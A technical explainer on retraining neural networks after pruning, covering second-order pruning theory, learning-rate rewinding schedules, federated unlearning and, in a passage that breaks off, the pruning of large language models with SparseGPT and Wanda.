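# Recovery fine-tuning after pruning in federated and centralised models

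## What pruning removes and why the remaining weights need training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Pruning removes some of those weights after training, either by setting them to zero or by deleting whole parts of the network, usually to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Accuracy tends to drop, sometimes to the level of guessing, so researchers usually train the remaining weights further, a step known generally as recovery training. More recently, researchers have also pruned networks to remove something they have learned, such as one category of image or one participant's contribution to a shared training scheme, and they train these networks afterwards too.

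Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. At each step, an algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these moves, and most schedules start with a high rate and end with a low one. An epoch is one full pass through the data.

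Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, describe the standard sequence, which is to train the network to completion, prune it, then retrain it to recover the lost accuracy. In their notation, the mask m has one entry per weight, 1 if the weight is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the pruned network is the entry-by-entry product W ⊙ m of the weights and the mask. Fine-tuning starts from the final values of the surviving weights and uses a fixed low learning rate, typically the last one in the original schedule. The alternatives, known as rewinding, return to an earlier, larger learning rate. Alternating pruning and retraining over several rounds typically removes more weights at the same accuracy than pruning in one shot.

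The simplest pruning rule is to remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights from anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers. A channel is one of the feature detectors inside a layer of an image network. The scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning may save no time on ordinary hardware until a large fraction of the weights has been removed, whereas removing channels makes the network itself smaller.

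Hard pruning holds the removed weights at zero throughout recovery, while soft pruning lets them train again. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, around 1990), which underlies much of the theory below, defined deletion as setting a parameter to zero "and freezing it there", but briefly mentioned a variant that lets deleted parameters adapt again. Soft pruning doesn't help with compression, since the network ends up as large as it began. It may still improve test accuracy, because *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues, 2019) found that the gains pruning sometimes brings do not depend on permanent removal. Soft pruning is riskier when the goal is forgetting, because the weights that carried the unwanted material can grow back.

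### Federated rounds and the data to forget

Federated learning trains a model across many devices or institutions, called clients, which keep their data to themselves. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the round that a server repeats until training converges. The server selects some of the clients, and each one downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends back an update. The server then combines the updates, commonly by averaging them, into a new global model. Recovery training in this setting means more of these rounds, so it requires communication as well as computation. As in other federated training, clients may hold quite different data (non-IID data), so their updates can conflict.

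An unlearning request divides the training data into the forget data, whose influence must be removed, and the retained data. The surest way to comply is to train a new model from scratch on the retained data alone. This often takes too much computation to do on demand, but an unlearning method succeeds to the extent that its model behaves like the retrained one. To reduce the computation, Wang and colleagues had the server prune the channels most specific to an unwanted class. The clients then ran ordinary federated training without that class's images.

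### The loss that a deleted weight adds

Even if a pruning rule finds the weights that matter least, removing them harms the network more than it has to, because training fitted the remaining weights to work alongside the removed ones. If two weights respond to much the same pattern in the input, training splits the response between them. When one is deleted, the other still has the value that worked when both were present.

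Le Cun and colleagues gave the damage a mathematical form, although their own approximation left out the part that explains recovery. For a small change δw in the weights, the loss E changes by

δE = Σ g_i δw_i + ½ Σ H_ij δw_i δw_j + higher-order terms

Here g_i is the slope of the loss along weight i. The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the curvatures: H_ii measures how sharply the loss bends when weight i moves alone, and H_ij measures how much a move in weight i changes the slope along weight j. Le Cun and colleagues then simplified three times. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so every slope is zero. They dropped the higher-order terms. And they dropped every H_ij with i different from j, largely because H for their network of about 2,600 parameters already had some 6.5 million entries. What survives is a price for deleting weight q while nothing else moves:

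added loss = H_qq w_q² / 2

They called this predicted increase in loss the weight's saliency. It improves on magnitude because deleting a large weight in a flat direction of the loss can do less harm than deleting a small weight in a steep one. In a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 free parameters, the sum of the saliencies predicted the actual loss well until about 800 parameters (30%) had been deleted, but not beyond that. With retraining, training and test error stayed almost the same with up to 1,500 parameters (roughly 60%) deleted.

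Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the cross terms back a few years later. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes weight q and at the same time moves all the other weights to wherever they best make up for the loss. Formally, it minimises ½ δwᵀHδw subject to the constraint δw_q = −w_q. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies Hδw = −λe_q, where e_q is the vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere, and the constraint then fixes λ at w_q / (H⁻¹)_qq. The adjustment and its cost follow:

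δw = −(w_q / (H⁻¹)_qq) H⁻¹e_q

added loss = w_q² / (2 (H⁻¹)_qq)

A two-weight example shows how adjusting the remaining weight reduces the loss added by pruning. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 at a minimum where each weight has curvature 1 and the cross term H₁₂ is 0.8. Deleting w₂ without changing w₁ adds 1 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 to the loss. The inverse of H has diagonal entries of 1/0.36, about 2.78, and off-diagonal entries of −0.8/0.36, about −2.22. The update that minimises the added loss therefore changes w₁ by −(0.5/2.78) × (−2.22) = 0.4, to 1.4, and the added loss falls to 0.25 / (2 × 2.78) = 0.045. By compensating for part of the effect of deleting w₂, this adjustment removes 0.080 of the 0.125 increase, or 64%.

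That 64% is the square of 0.8. For any pair of weights, the recoverable fraction is ρ², where ρ is the cross term divided by the square root of the product of the two curvatures. ρ can be read as a correlation. Hassibi and Stork show that when a network trained with squared error fits its data well, H is the average over training examples of products of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, so H₁₂ is large when the two weights change the output in the same way on the same examples. If ρ = 0, the two weights' effects are unrelated, so the best value of w₁ does not change and the whole 0.125 is permanent. In a larger network, the recoverable fraction is 1 − 1/(H_qq (H⁻¹)_qq), which measures how well all the other weights together can compensate for the missing one.

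Gradient descent reaches the same solution without inverting a matrix. With w₂ held at zero and a learning rate of 0.5, the first three steps take w₁ from 1 to 1.2, 1.3 and 1.35, and the added loss falls from 0.125 to 0.065, 0.050 and 0.046. This is a small example of recovery training. More steps cannot bring the added loss below 0.045, because no value of w₁ fully compensates for removing w₂.

Hassibi and Stork thought a great deal depends on choosing the right weights to delete, and they called it "simply wishful thinking" to expect a network to recover from many wrong deletions. They trained a nine-weight network on the exclusive-or problem (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) and deleted a single weight using each of three rules. Each rule led to a different choice. Retraining could not repair the network after deletion by magnitude or by Optimal Brain Damage, whereas Optimal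 Brain Surgeon adjusted the remaining weights and kept the error at zero.

A nine-weight network has almost no redundancy, though, and the evidence from larger networks points the other way. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, tested several modern descendants of Optimal Brain Surgeon, separating the choice of which weights to remove from the adjustment of those that remain. On MobileNet, a compact image classifier, the sophisticated choices beat plain magnitude by two percentage points at most. Nearly all of the advantage came from the adjustment, and magnitude pruning followed by the same adjustment did about as well as the full methods. So for networks of ordinary size, adjusting the surviving weights seems to matter more than refining how they are selected.

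### Where the formula gives out

Pruned networks need retraining even though one formula gives the best adjustment, because the formula describes a small step away from a perfect minimum. Real pruning takes a larger step, usually from an imperfect minimum. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists what the theory needs: a well-trained model with negligible slopes, an invertible Hessian, and a perturbation small enough for the curvature to stay constant along the way. Any of these conditions can fail. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero slopes are rare in trained convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. Hassibi and Stork noted that the Hessian normally has no well-defined inverse before much pruning has taken place, and they added a small constant to its diagonal to get one.

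The size of the change in the weights is the more serious problem. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) calls the quadratic model "extremely likely to be wrong" when the total change is large, as it can be when many weights are removed at once. The measurements in *Efficient Joint Optimization of Layer-Adaptive Weight Pruning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) fit this, as the error of a similar approximation grows substantially once more than about half the weights are gone. Pruning in several small steps and recomputing the curvature each time helps. But the model also assumes that the network is at a minimum, and without some training between steps, this is no longer true after the first one.

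Pruning damage also accumulates across layers, which considering each weight separately misses. A layer that has lost weights produces a weaker signal, meaning one that varies less from input to input, and the next layer weakens it further. Saikumar and Varghese calculate that if each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it receives, 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, remains at the end. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signal using a mean and variance stored during training. After pruning, these stored statistics no longer match the signal, so the rescaling does not restore it. A ResNet-20, a small image classifier, assigned more than 99.4% of test images to a single class after 90% of its weights were removed.

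This part of the damage can be repaired with little computation and without changing any weights, by passing a few batches of images through the pruned network and storing fresh statistics. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, pruned 70% of the weights of a larger network, ResNet-50, which cut its accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images from 93.33% to 10.87%, barely above chance. Fresh statistics alone raised it to 88.58%, which shows that the remaining weights still held almost everything the network needed and that most of the loss came from the signal being at the wrong scale.

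At 90% pruning, the same repair reached only 28.04%. Rescaling each channel separately before refreshing the statistics raised that to 55.59%, still nearly 38 points short. Saikumar and Varghese call signal collapse the root cause of the accuracy loss, which looks about right for moderate pruning but is too strong a claim for heavy pruning. Even with corrected statistics, their own ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity scored 49.16%, compared with 91.57% before pruning, so much of the loss had a cause other than stale statistics.

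The accuracy a pruned model recovers also depends on how the pruning is distributed across its layers. In *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability*, Zhan, Hu and He (2026) removed 90% of a ResNet-50's weights under two standard allocation rules, then applied the same repair to both pruned networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.24% with one rule and 79.92% with the other. Which rule did better depended on the network and the dataset, so neither is a safe default.

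Gradient training can handle all of this because it relies on few assumptions. It recomputes the slope at the current weights at every step and never needs H, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. However, it takes time and data. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that partial data worked less and less well as compression rose to around 60%, and it describes recovery at that level as a "re-learning task", in which the model has to develop new internal structure.

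### The recovered share

Comparing recoveries calls for a common measure. The recovered share is the accuracy that recovery training regains divided by the accuracy that pruning cost:

recovered share = (accuracy after recovery − accuracy after pruning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after pruning)

In *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025), removing 75% of a ResNet-18's weights lowered its accuracy by 19.99 points. The pruned model regained 19.81 of those points through distillation, which trained it to match the outputs of the unpruned original. The share of lost accuracy regained can also be calculated for repairs without gradient training. The table compares the ResNet-18 result with Saikumar and Varghese's figures for CHITA, a descendant of Optimal Brain Surgeon that makes a single second-order adjustment.

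| Network and repair | Weights removed | After pruning | After repair | Original | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, distillation | 75% | 73.29% | 93.10% | 93.28% | 99% |
| MobileNet, one adjustment | 40% | 69.16% | 71.50% | 71.96% | 84% |
| MobileNet, one adjustment | 60% | 41.94% | 67.30% | 71.96% | 84% |
| MobileNet, one adjustment | 70% | 6.78% | 59.40% | 71.96% | 81% |
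| MobileNet, one adjustment | 80% | 0.11% | 29.78% | 71.96% | 41% |

In the MobileNet rows, the single formula holds up at lower levels of removal and then fails rather suddenly. (The "after pruning" figures there come from magnitude pruning, which chooses nearly the same weights.) These rows also show that the share means little without the underlying accuracies. It is 84% at both 40% and 60% removal, but the network is half a point short of its original accuracy at 40% and almost five points short at 60%.

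Recovery can also exceed 100%. One reason is that the original network may have had room to improve with further training. Renda and colleagues found that retraining with the larger learning rates of the original schedule typically left lightly pruned networks more accurate than they had been before pruning. Another reason is that removing weights can act as a regulariser, something that discourages a network from memorising its training examples. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) attributes the benefit to these two causes, and Bartoldson and colleagues liken the second to injecting noise. However, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) found in *Optimal Brain Surgeon* that the retraining Optimal Brain Damage requires may lead to worse performance on new data.

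New training data can inflate the recovered share even more. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Your Pruning*, pruned image tokens (the pieces into which a model divides a picture) instead of weights in models that answer questions about images, but the same calculation applies. In one configuration, pruning reduced the average score to 81.0% of the original, and further training with pruning switched on raised it to 106.8%. The recovered share is 136% when measured against the original score, but 82.5% when measured against the unpruned model after the same training, which reached 112.2%. Most of the apparent recovery was ordinary improvement from new data, since 21.7 of the 25.8 percentage points gained appeared even when the model was trained without pruning and pruned only at test time.

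The remedy is to train an unpruned copy in the same way and use it as a control. Zhang (2026) did this in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a study of whether pruned image models are easier to interpret, and found that fine-tuning alone shifted several of the measures about as much as pruning did. Even a control leaves some noise when pruning does little damage. One of Yin and colleagues' controlled shares is 103.7% of a gap of only 3.2 points, an excess of a tenth of a point.

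### What ought to come back

When a model is pruned for compression, fine-tuning should restore accuracy on every task, so the recovered share should be near 100% throughout. When it is pruned for unlearning, accuracy should be measured separately on the retained data and the forget data. It should recover fully on the retained data, while on the forget data it should match the accuracy of a model retrained without that data. That accuracy is close to zero for a deleted class, but often higher for a departing client. Other clients may hold similar data, so a model that never saw the departing client's examples would still get many of them right.

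The two-weight example shows why the second figure needs watching. Recovery works because the surviving weights compensate for the deleted ones, and the mathematics is the same whether or not the restored function is wanted. In unlearning, only the choice of data separates the two cases, because the loss and its slopes and curvatures are computed from retained examples alone. This protects against relearning to the extent that the forgotten material has nothing in common with what remains. Wang and colleagues show a channel in an image network that responds to heads and helps to identify animals in general. Pruning such a channel to remove one animal also harms recognition of the others, so recovery training on the others is likely to build another head detector, which would work just as well for the forgotten animal. Their scoring rule is meant to avoid this by favouring the pruning of channels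 that respond strongly to the unwanted class and weakly to the rest. Continued training without pruning does not solve the problem, because when a network already does well on the retained data, further training on that data does little to change what it has learned about anything else.

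## Learning-rate schedules for recovery, tested on image and translation networks

The learning rate strongly affects how much accuracy recovery training regains. In the two-weight example, the surviving weight covered seven-eighths of the distance to its new best value in three steps, because the rate was 0.5. At a rate of 0.005, it would have needed about 138 steps to cover half the distance. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, because its low fixed rate suits small adjustments to an almost finished network, and a heavily pruned network needs larger ones. Fine-tuning was still the standard method in 2020, when Renda and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in an experiment that shaped most later work.

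In their notation, W_g stands for the weights after g epochs, T for the length of the original training and S[g] for the learning rate at epoch g. TRAINᵗ(W, m, g) means training the pruned network W ⊙ m for t epochs, following the original schedule from epoch g onwards. Past epoch T, the schedule stays at its last value. The three methods are then:

- fine-tuning: TRAINᵗ(W_T, m, T)
- weight rewinding: TRAINᵗ(W_(T−t), m, T−t)
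- learning-rate rewinding: TRAINᵗ(W_T, m, T−t)

Weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to the values they had t epochs before the end of training, then repeats those epochs with the mask in place. It comes from work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, a conjecture by Frankle and Carbin that a large network contains small subnetworks that can reach full accuracy when trained alone from their initial values. Renda and colleagues proposed learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the final weights and rewinds only the learning-rate schedule.

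For ResNet-50, the original schedule lasts 90 epochs. The learning rate climbs to 0.4 over the first five epochs, then falls tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80, ending at 0.0004. The table shows what each method would do with 45 epochs of retraining. Its last row combines earlier weights with the fine-tuning rate, a control that Renda and colleagues also ran.

| Method | Starting weights | Learning rates over 45 epochs |
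|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | epoch 90 | 0.0004 throughout |
| Learning-rate rewinding | epoch 90 | 0.04 for 15 epochs, 0.004 for 20, 0.0004 for 10 |
| Weight rewinding | epoch 45 | 0.04 for 15 epochs, 0.004 for 20, 0.0004 for 10 |
| Low-rate weight rewinding | epoch 45 | 0.0004 throughout |

Learning-rate rewinding starts at 100 times the fine-tuning rate. With ten epochs or fewer, however, it is the same as fine-tuning, because the original schedule used the fine-tuning rate of 0.0004 for its last ten epochs.

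### What rewinding gained and what it cost

Renda and colleagues tested ResNet-56, which has 852,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. They tested ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which have 21.8 million and 25.5 million weights, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also tested GNMT, a network with 165 million weights that translates English into German. For each network they tried ten retraining lengths, spread evenly up to the full original training time, and ran everything three times. They removed the smallest weights either all at once or in repeated cycles, with each cycle removing 20% of the remaining weights. In some of the image networks they also pruned whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one channel.

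Fine-tuning, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding differed little at low compression, but fine-tuning lost more accuracy than either kind of rewinding at higher compression. Learning-rate rewinding matched or slightly beat weight rewinding throughout. For unstructured pruning, both kinds of rewinding outperformed fine-tuning on every network when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Retraining for about half of the original time gave most of the gain, although learning-rate rewinding usually kept improving slightly with longer retraining.

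The upper limit of 90% applies only to weight rewinding, which does badly when it returns the weights almost to their random starting values. The lower limit probably reflects the shape of the schedules. ResNet-56 trained at its final learning rate for the last 46 of its 182 epochs, or 25%, so rewinding the learning rate by less than that leaves the rate unchanged.

In the best-known result, a ResNet-50 kept its original accuracy at 5.96 times compression (the ratio of original to remaining weights). After k cycles of removing 20% of the remaining weights, a fraction 0.8ᵏ is left, so eight cycles leave 16.8% and give a compression of 1/0.8⁸ = 5.96. Each cycle repeats the full 90 epochs, so the total, including the original training, is T(1 + k) = 90 × 9 = 810 epochs. The computation needed to run the network fell by a factor of 4.8, compared with 1.7 for a fine-tuned network of similar accuracy.

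Renda and colleagues cite a competing method that used reinforcement learning to decide how much to prune from each layer and retrained a ResNet-50 for 376 epochs to reach 5.13× compression. They point out that epoch counts like this omit the trial runs needed to find good settings, whereas their own procedure uses the same pruning settings for every network.

*Reproducibility Study* (2021) repeated the comparison on CIFAR images and confirmed the main claims, but found that learning-rate rewinding lost accuracy on a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) when only a small share of the weights had been pruned. A lightly pruned network has little accuracy to regain, so disturbing weights that already work well may do more harm than good.

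### Why larger learning rates help

Renda and colleagues did not investigate why rewinding works, but their control suggests that the benefit comes from the larger learning rates. Rewinding the weights and retraining at a low rate gave much lower accuracy than the best method and slightly lower accuracy than fine-tuning. The larger rates helped even without rewinding the weights.

Rewinding might work partly because it retraces the end of the original training schedule. Le and Hua (2021), in *Network Pruning That Matters*, tested this with two schedules that depart from it. One compresses the whole original schedule into the retraining time. The other, which they call cyclic restarting, raises the learning rate to its original peak and then lowers it along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10, both performed about as well as learning-rate rewinding or better, and all three beat fine-tuning. Le and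 Hua concluded that large learning rates explain the success of rewinding. They conjectured that a pruned network sits in a poor local minimum, a dip in the loss that small steps cannot leave.

One of their experiments suggests that low learning rates can limit recovery as well as slow it. They took image networks that had been softly pruned during training, removed the pruned filters, and trained the networks further. A ResNet-56 that had lost 40% of its filters scored 67.69% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. It scored 67.64% after 200 more epochs of fine-tuning at a low rate, while 50 epochs of cyclic restarting produced a small gain, to 68.78%.

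In *Cyclic Sparse Training*, Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024) found better evidence about local minima. They trained sparse networks through repeated cycles, restoring the high learning rate at the start of each one, and then blended the weights from the ends of consecutive cycles. The blended networks had a higher training loss than the two networks they combined, so each cycle had crossed a region of higher loss and settled in a different minimum. The later minima were also flatter, which tends to go with better accuracy on new data. A single rise and fall of the learning rate over the same number of epochs worked less well, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

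But some of this gain isn't recovery, because an unpruned network also improved when Gadhikar and colleagues gave it the same repeated cycles. Its accuracy levelled off after the first few cycles and ended above the pruned networks' best. This helps to explain why lightly pruned networks can end up more accurate than the originals after rewinding.

The learning rate also affects comparisons between pruning rules. Le and Hua removed randomly chosen filters from a ResNet-34, taking as many from each layer as an earlier method that removed the filters with the smallest weights. The randomly pruned network scored 73.47% on ImageNet after cyclic restarting, compared with 72.96% for the carefully pruned one after fine-tuning. On CIFAR, where they retrained both kinds of network the same way, the carefully pruned networks scored higher. Removing individual weights at random also performed badly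 at high sparsity. The choice of weights therefore matters, but a half-point difference between two pruning methods means little unless both used the same recovery schedule.

### Short budgets

Large learning rates move the weights quickly, but they also keep them from settling into a minimum until the rate comes down, which is a drawback when retraining is short. Le and Hua saw this on ImageNet, where cyclic restarting of a ResNet-34 did worse than fine-tuning until retraining lasted more than about 45 epochs.

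In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining*, Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta (2021) treated recovery as budgeted training, in which the number of epochs is fixed in advance and the learning-rate schedule must fit within it. Earlier work on ordinary training had found that compressing a whole schedule into the budget works better than using only part of it, and that a linear decrease works best when the budget is small. By this reasoning, learning-rate rewinding is a poor choice for short retraining, because it uses only the low-rate end of the schedule.

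Their linear schedule starts from the original peak rate and falls to zero. They also proposed a version that adapts the starting rate to the damage and the time available. It multiplies the peak rate by the larger of two numbers:

d₁ = ‖W − Wᵖ‖ / (‖W‖ √s)

d₂ = retraining epochs / original training epochs

Here Wᵖ is the pruned weight vector, s is the fraction of the remaining weights that the latest pruning step removed, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. If pruning removes half the weights and these account for 2% of the sum of squares, d₁ is √0.02 / √0.5 = 0.2. With 10 epochs of retraining after 90 of training, d₂ is 0.11, so retraining starts at a fifth of the peak rate. With 45 epochs, d₂ is 0.5 and retraining starts at half the peak. The starting rate is therefore higher when pruning does more damage or retraining lasts longer.

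Zimmer and colleagues compared these schedules on a ResNet-50 pruned in one shot. The figures below are accuracies on ImageNet.

| Schedule | 70% removed, 2 epochs | 70% removed, 10 epochs | 90% removed, 2 epochs | 90% removed, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.51% | 74.44% | 56.75% | 64.61% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 73.50% | 74.45% | 56.75% | 64.60% |
| Original schedule, compressed | 70.93% | 73.69% | 67.19% | 70.80% |
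| Linear from the peak rate | 72.39% | 74.34% | 68.90% | 71.53% |
| Linear from an adapted rate | 73.69% | 74.89% | 69.56% | 71.99% |

Fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding give results within a hundredth of a point of each other, which is expected when the rewound schedule uses only the final learning rate. At 90% removal, two epochs with the adapted schedule beat ten epochs of fine-tuning by five points. But at 70% removal with two epochs, fine-tuning beats the linear schedule that starts at the peak learning rate by more than a point, because the network has less damage to repair and no time to settle after large steps.

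These results favour a more limited explanation than Le and Hua's. Large rates help when the network has much to recover and retraining lasts long enough for the rate to fall again, and the best starting rate lies between the two extremes. *SPRUNN* (2026) reports the same pattern for a pruned ResNet-20, whose accuracy peaked at 91.53% with a retraining rate of 0.007 and was lower at smaller and larger rates. Researchers have also used similar schedules for text models. *Small LLMs* (2026), which compares pruned language models with models trained from scratch, used cosine decay in every run and chose the peak rate separately for each experiment.

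### One-shot and iterative pruning under a budget

Better schedules also reduce the amount of retraining that iterative pruning needs. On ResNet-56, Zimmer and colleagues matched the results of Renda and colleagues' procedure at 90%, 95% and 98% sparsity with about 100 epochs of retraining, compared with 2,000, 2,800 and 3,600 for the original. The comparison somewhat favours the shorter retraining, because they searched over 11 cycle lengths and up to six cycles and reported the best result for each total number of epochs. Even so, most of the original retraining seems to have been unnecessary.

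They then included the original training in the same budget. A ResNet-50 trained briefly from random weights, then pruned and retrained, for 90 epochs in total, reached 75.08% on ImageNet at 80% sparsity and 73.53% at 90%. The second figure is higher than the 71.99% in the table, which took 90 epochs of training plus ten of retraining. Some of the epochs used to fully train a network before pruning seem better spent on retraining it afterwards.

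Methods that prune gradually during training aim to make retraining unnecessary. Most of those in the comparison did worse than Zimmer and colleagues' approach, but two did better at 90% sparsity, with accuracies of 74.05% and 74.29%. Both can bring pruned weights back into use during training, which Zimmer and colleagues' hard pruning does not allow.

How long to retrain after each pruning step is still largely a matter of habit. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) notes that one-shot pruning usually needs one long recovery, while iterative pruning needs several short ones, sometimes of a single epoch each. It recommends early stopping, which ends each recovery when accuracy stops improving, because a fixed length can be too short after damaging pruning and wasteful after mild pruning. The timing of pruning may also matter. *Optimizing Learning Rate Schedules for Iterative Pruning of Deep Neural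 Networks* (2022) cites earlier evidence that networks recover more easily when pruned while the learning rate is still large.

### What the surviving weights contribute

Learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the final weights, works better than weight rewinding, which returns to earlier ones. Both use the same learning rates, so the rates alone do not explain the difference. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, traced much of it to the signs of the weights (positive or negative).

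They proved this for a network small enough to solve exactly. It has one hidden neuron, computes a·max(wx, 0), and is trained to learn max(x, 0). If w starts out negative, the neuron is active only on negative inputs, where the correct output is zero, and inactive on the positive inputs it should learn from. No gradient then pushes w towards the right sign. Learning also fails if a starts out negative, so with random signs the network succeeds one time in four.

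When the neuron has several inputs, each with its own weight, training can correct a relevant weight that starts negative. The other inputs sometimes activate the neuron while the relevant input is positive, and training can then push the relevant weight from negative to positive. Pruning later removes the irrelevant inputs. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the corrected sign, but rewinding to the starting weights brings back the wrong one. Extra inputs do not correct a negative *a*, so learning-rate rewinding still fails half the time, compared with three-quarters for rewinding to the starting weights.

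Larger networks behaved similarly. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, learning-rate rewinding settled most weight signs in the early cycles, while many weights were still present, whereas weight rewinding kept flipping them. The most direct test used the mask and signs that learning-rate rewinding had found but reset the weights' magnitudes in every cycle. The result matched full learning-rate rewinding on both CIFAR sets, so the mask and signs contained most of the useful information.

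This inheritance matters more at higher sparsity. Gadhikar and colleagues compared iterative pruning with learning-rate rewinding against training a network some of whose weights they had removed at random beforehand. Both methods used the same number of cycles on CIFAR-10. At 59% sparsity the randomly pruned network was slightly more accurate, at 92.20% against 92.00%, but it trailed by 1.2 points at 79% sparsity and by 3.4 at 95%. Repeated high learning rates can fully replace what pruning a trained network provides only when many weights remain.

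At high sparsity, the mask found by iterative pruning worked only with weights that had developed alongside it. With new random weights, it did no better than a random mask.

### Training the pruned network from scratch

Before the work on rewinding, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection to recovery training in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They kept the architectures of pruned networks, replaced the weights with new random ones and trained the networks from scratch. They trained each network for either the same number of epochs as the original large network or enough epochs to use about the same computation, up to twice the original number on ImageNet.

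With structured pruning, training from scratch almost always matched or outperformed fine-tuning. For two pruned versions of ResNet-34 on ImageNet, fine-tuning gave accuracies of 72.56% and 72.29%, while training from scratch with equal computation gave 73.03% and 72.91%. Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding a good number of channels for each layer, and that the inherited weights have little value.

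However, their fine-tuned networks had only 20 epochs on ImageNet at the lowest learning rate. Le and Hua kept the 20 epochs, switched to cyclic restarting with a peak of 0.01, and reached 73.44% and 73.14%. They describe this as beating training from scratch by a large margin, which overstates leads of 0.41 and 0.23 points. They took the from-scratch figures from Liu and colleagues, and their own fine-tuned networks had already scored 0.40 and 0.21 points above Liu and colleagues' versions. This difference between the two sets of experiments is about as large as the claimed advantage, so a tie is the safer reading. Still, the pruned networks needed only 20 epochs to match networks trained for more than 100.

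Renda and colleagues found a similar result with their own controls. After structured pruning, networks with new random weights roughly matched weight rewinding, although learning-rate rewinding could do better given enough epochs. Retraining the pruned network therefore makes sense for anyone who already has the large one, since it takes far less computation. But if the only aim is a smaller network of a known shape, there is little reason to train a large one first.

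Liu and colleagues got a different result for unstructured pruning. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed scored 76.09% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 74.91% when the same pattern of connections was trained from scratch with extra epochs. Fine-tuning the inherited weights at the lowest learning rate was enough to produce this advantage. One reason may be that removing whole channels leaves an ordinary, smaller network that standard training handles well, while removing scattered weights leaves an irregular one that is hard to train from random values.

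Liu and colleagues found that the learning rate also affected their test of the lottery ticket hypothesis. After unstructured pruning on CIFAR-10, resetting the surviving weights to their original starting values gave higher accuracy than new random values only when the initial learning rate was 0.01. At the more usual 0.1, the advantage disappeared, and both kinds of network were more accurate than the reset networks had been at 0.01.

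## Repairing a pruned language model piece by piece

The schedules in the previous section retrain every surviving weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large language model. Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, keeps running averages of each weight's recent slopes and of their squares. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) count four bytes each for the weight, its slope and the two averages, or 16 bytes in total. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the same total but assigns 12 of the bytes to the optimiser. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 112 gigabytes before it processes any text, while a typical GPU (graphics processor) in the studies below had 80. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues cut the requirement to seven bytes per weight, but for years before that, most researchers looked for ways to prune language models without retraining them.

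### SparseGPT and Wanda

Removing the smallest weights is the simplest way to prune a model, but it badly damaged OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. When Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed the smallest half of its weights in *SparseGPT*, its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word). A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens.

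*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the failure to a few internal features whose values are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these features can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

SparseGPT treats each weight matrix W as a separate problem. It runs 128 passages of web text, about 262,000 tokens in all, through the model and records the inputs X that reach the matrix. It then looks for a mask M and adjusted weights Ŵ that keep the matrix's output close to what it was:

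minimise ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

This error is quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula, which is only an approximation for a whole network, gives the exact best adjustment. The Hessian, XXᵀ, is the same for every row of the matrix, but each row loses different weights, so an exact solution would need a separate matrix inverse for each row, which would take far too long. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right and, when it removes a weight, adjusts only the weights to its right, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. Pruning OPT-175B took about four hours on one GPU, and its perplexity with half the weights removed was 8.21, slightly better than before pruning. Smaller models lost more, with perplexity rising from 12.47 to 13.48 in a version with 2.7 billion weights.

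Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, makes no adjustment at all. It scores each weight by its magnitude times the overall size of its input across the calibration text:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

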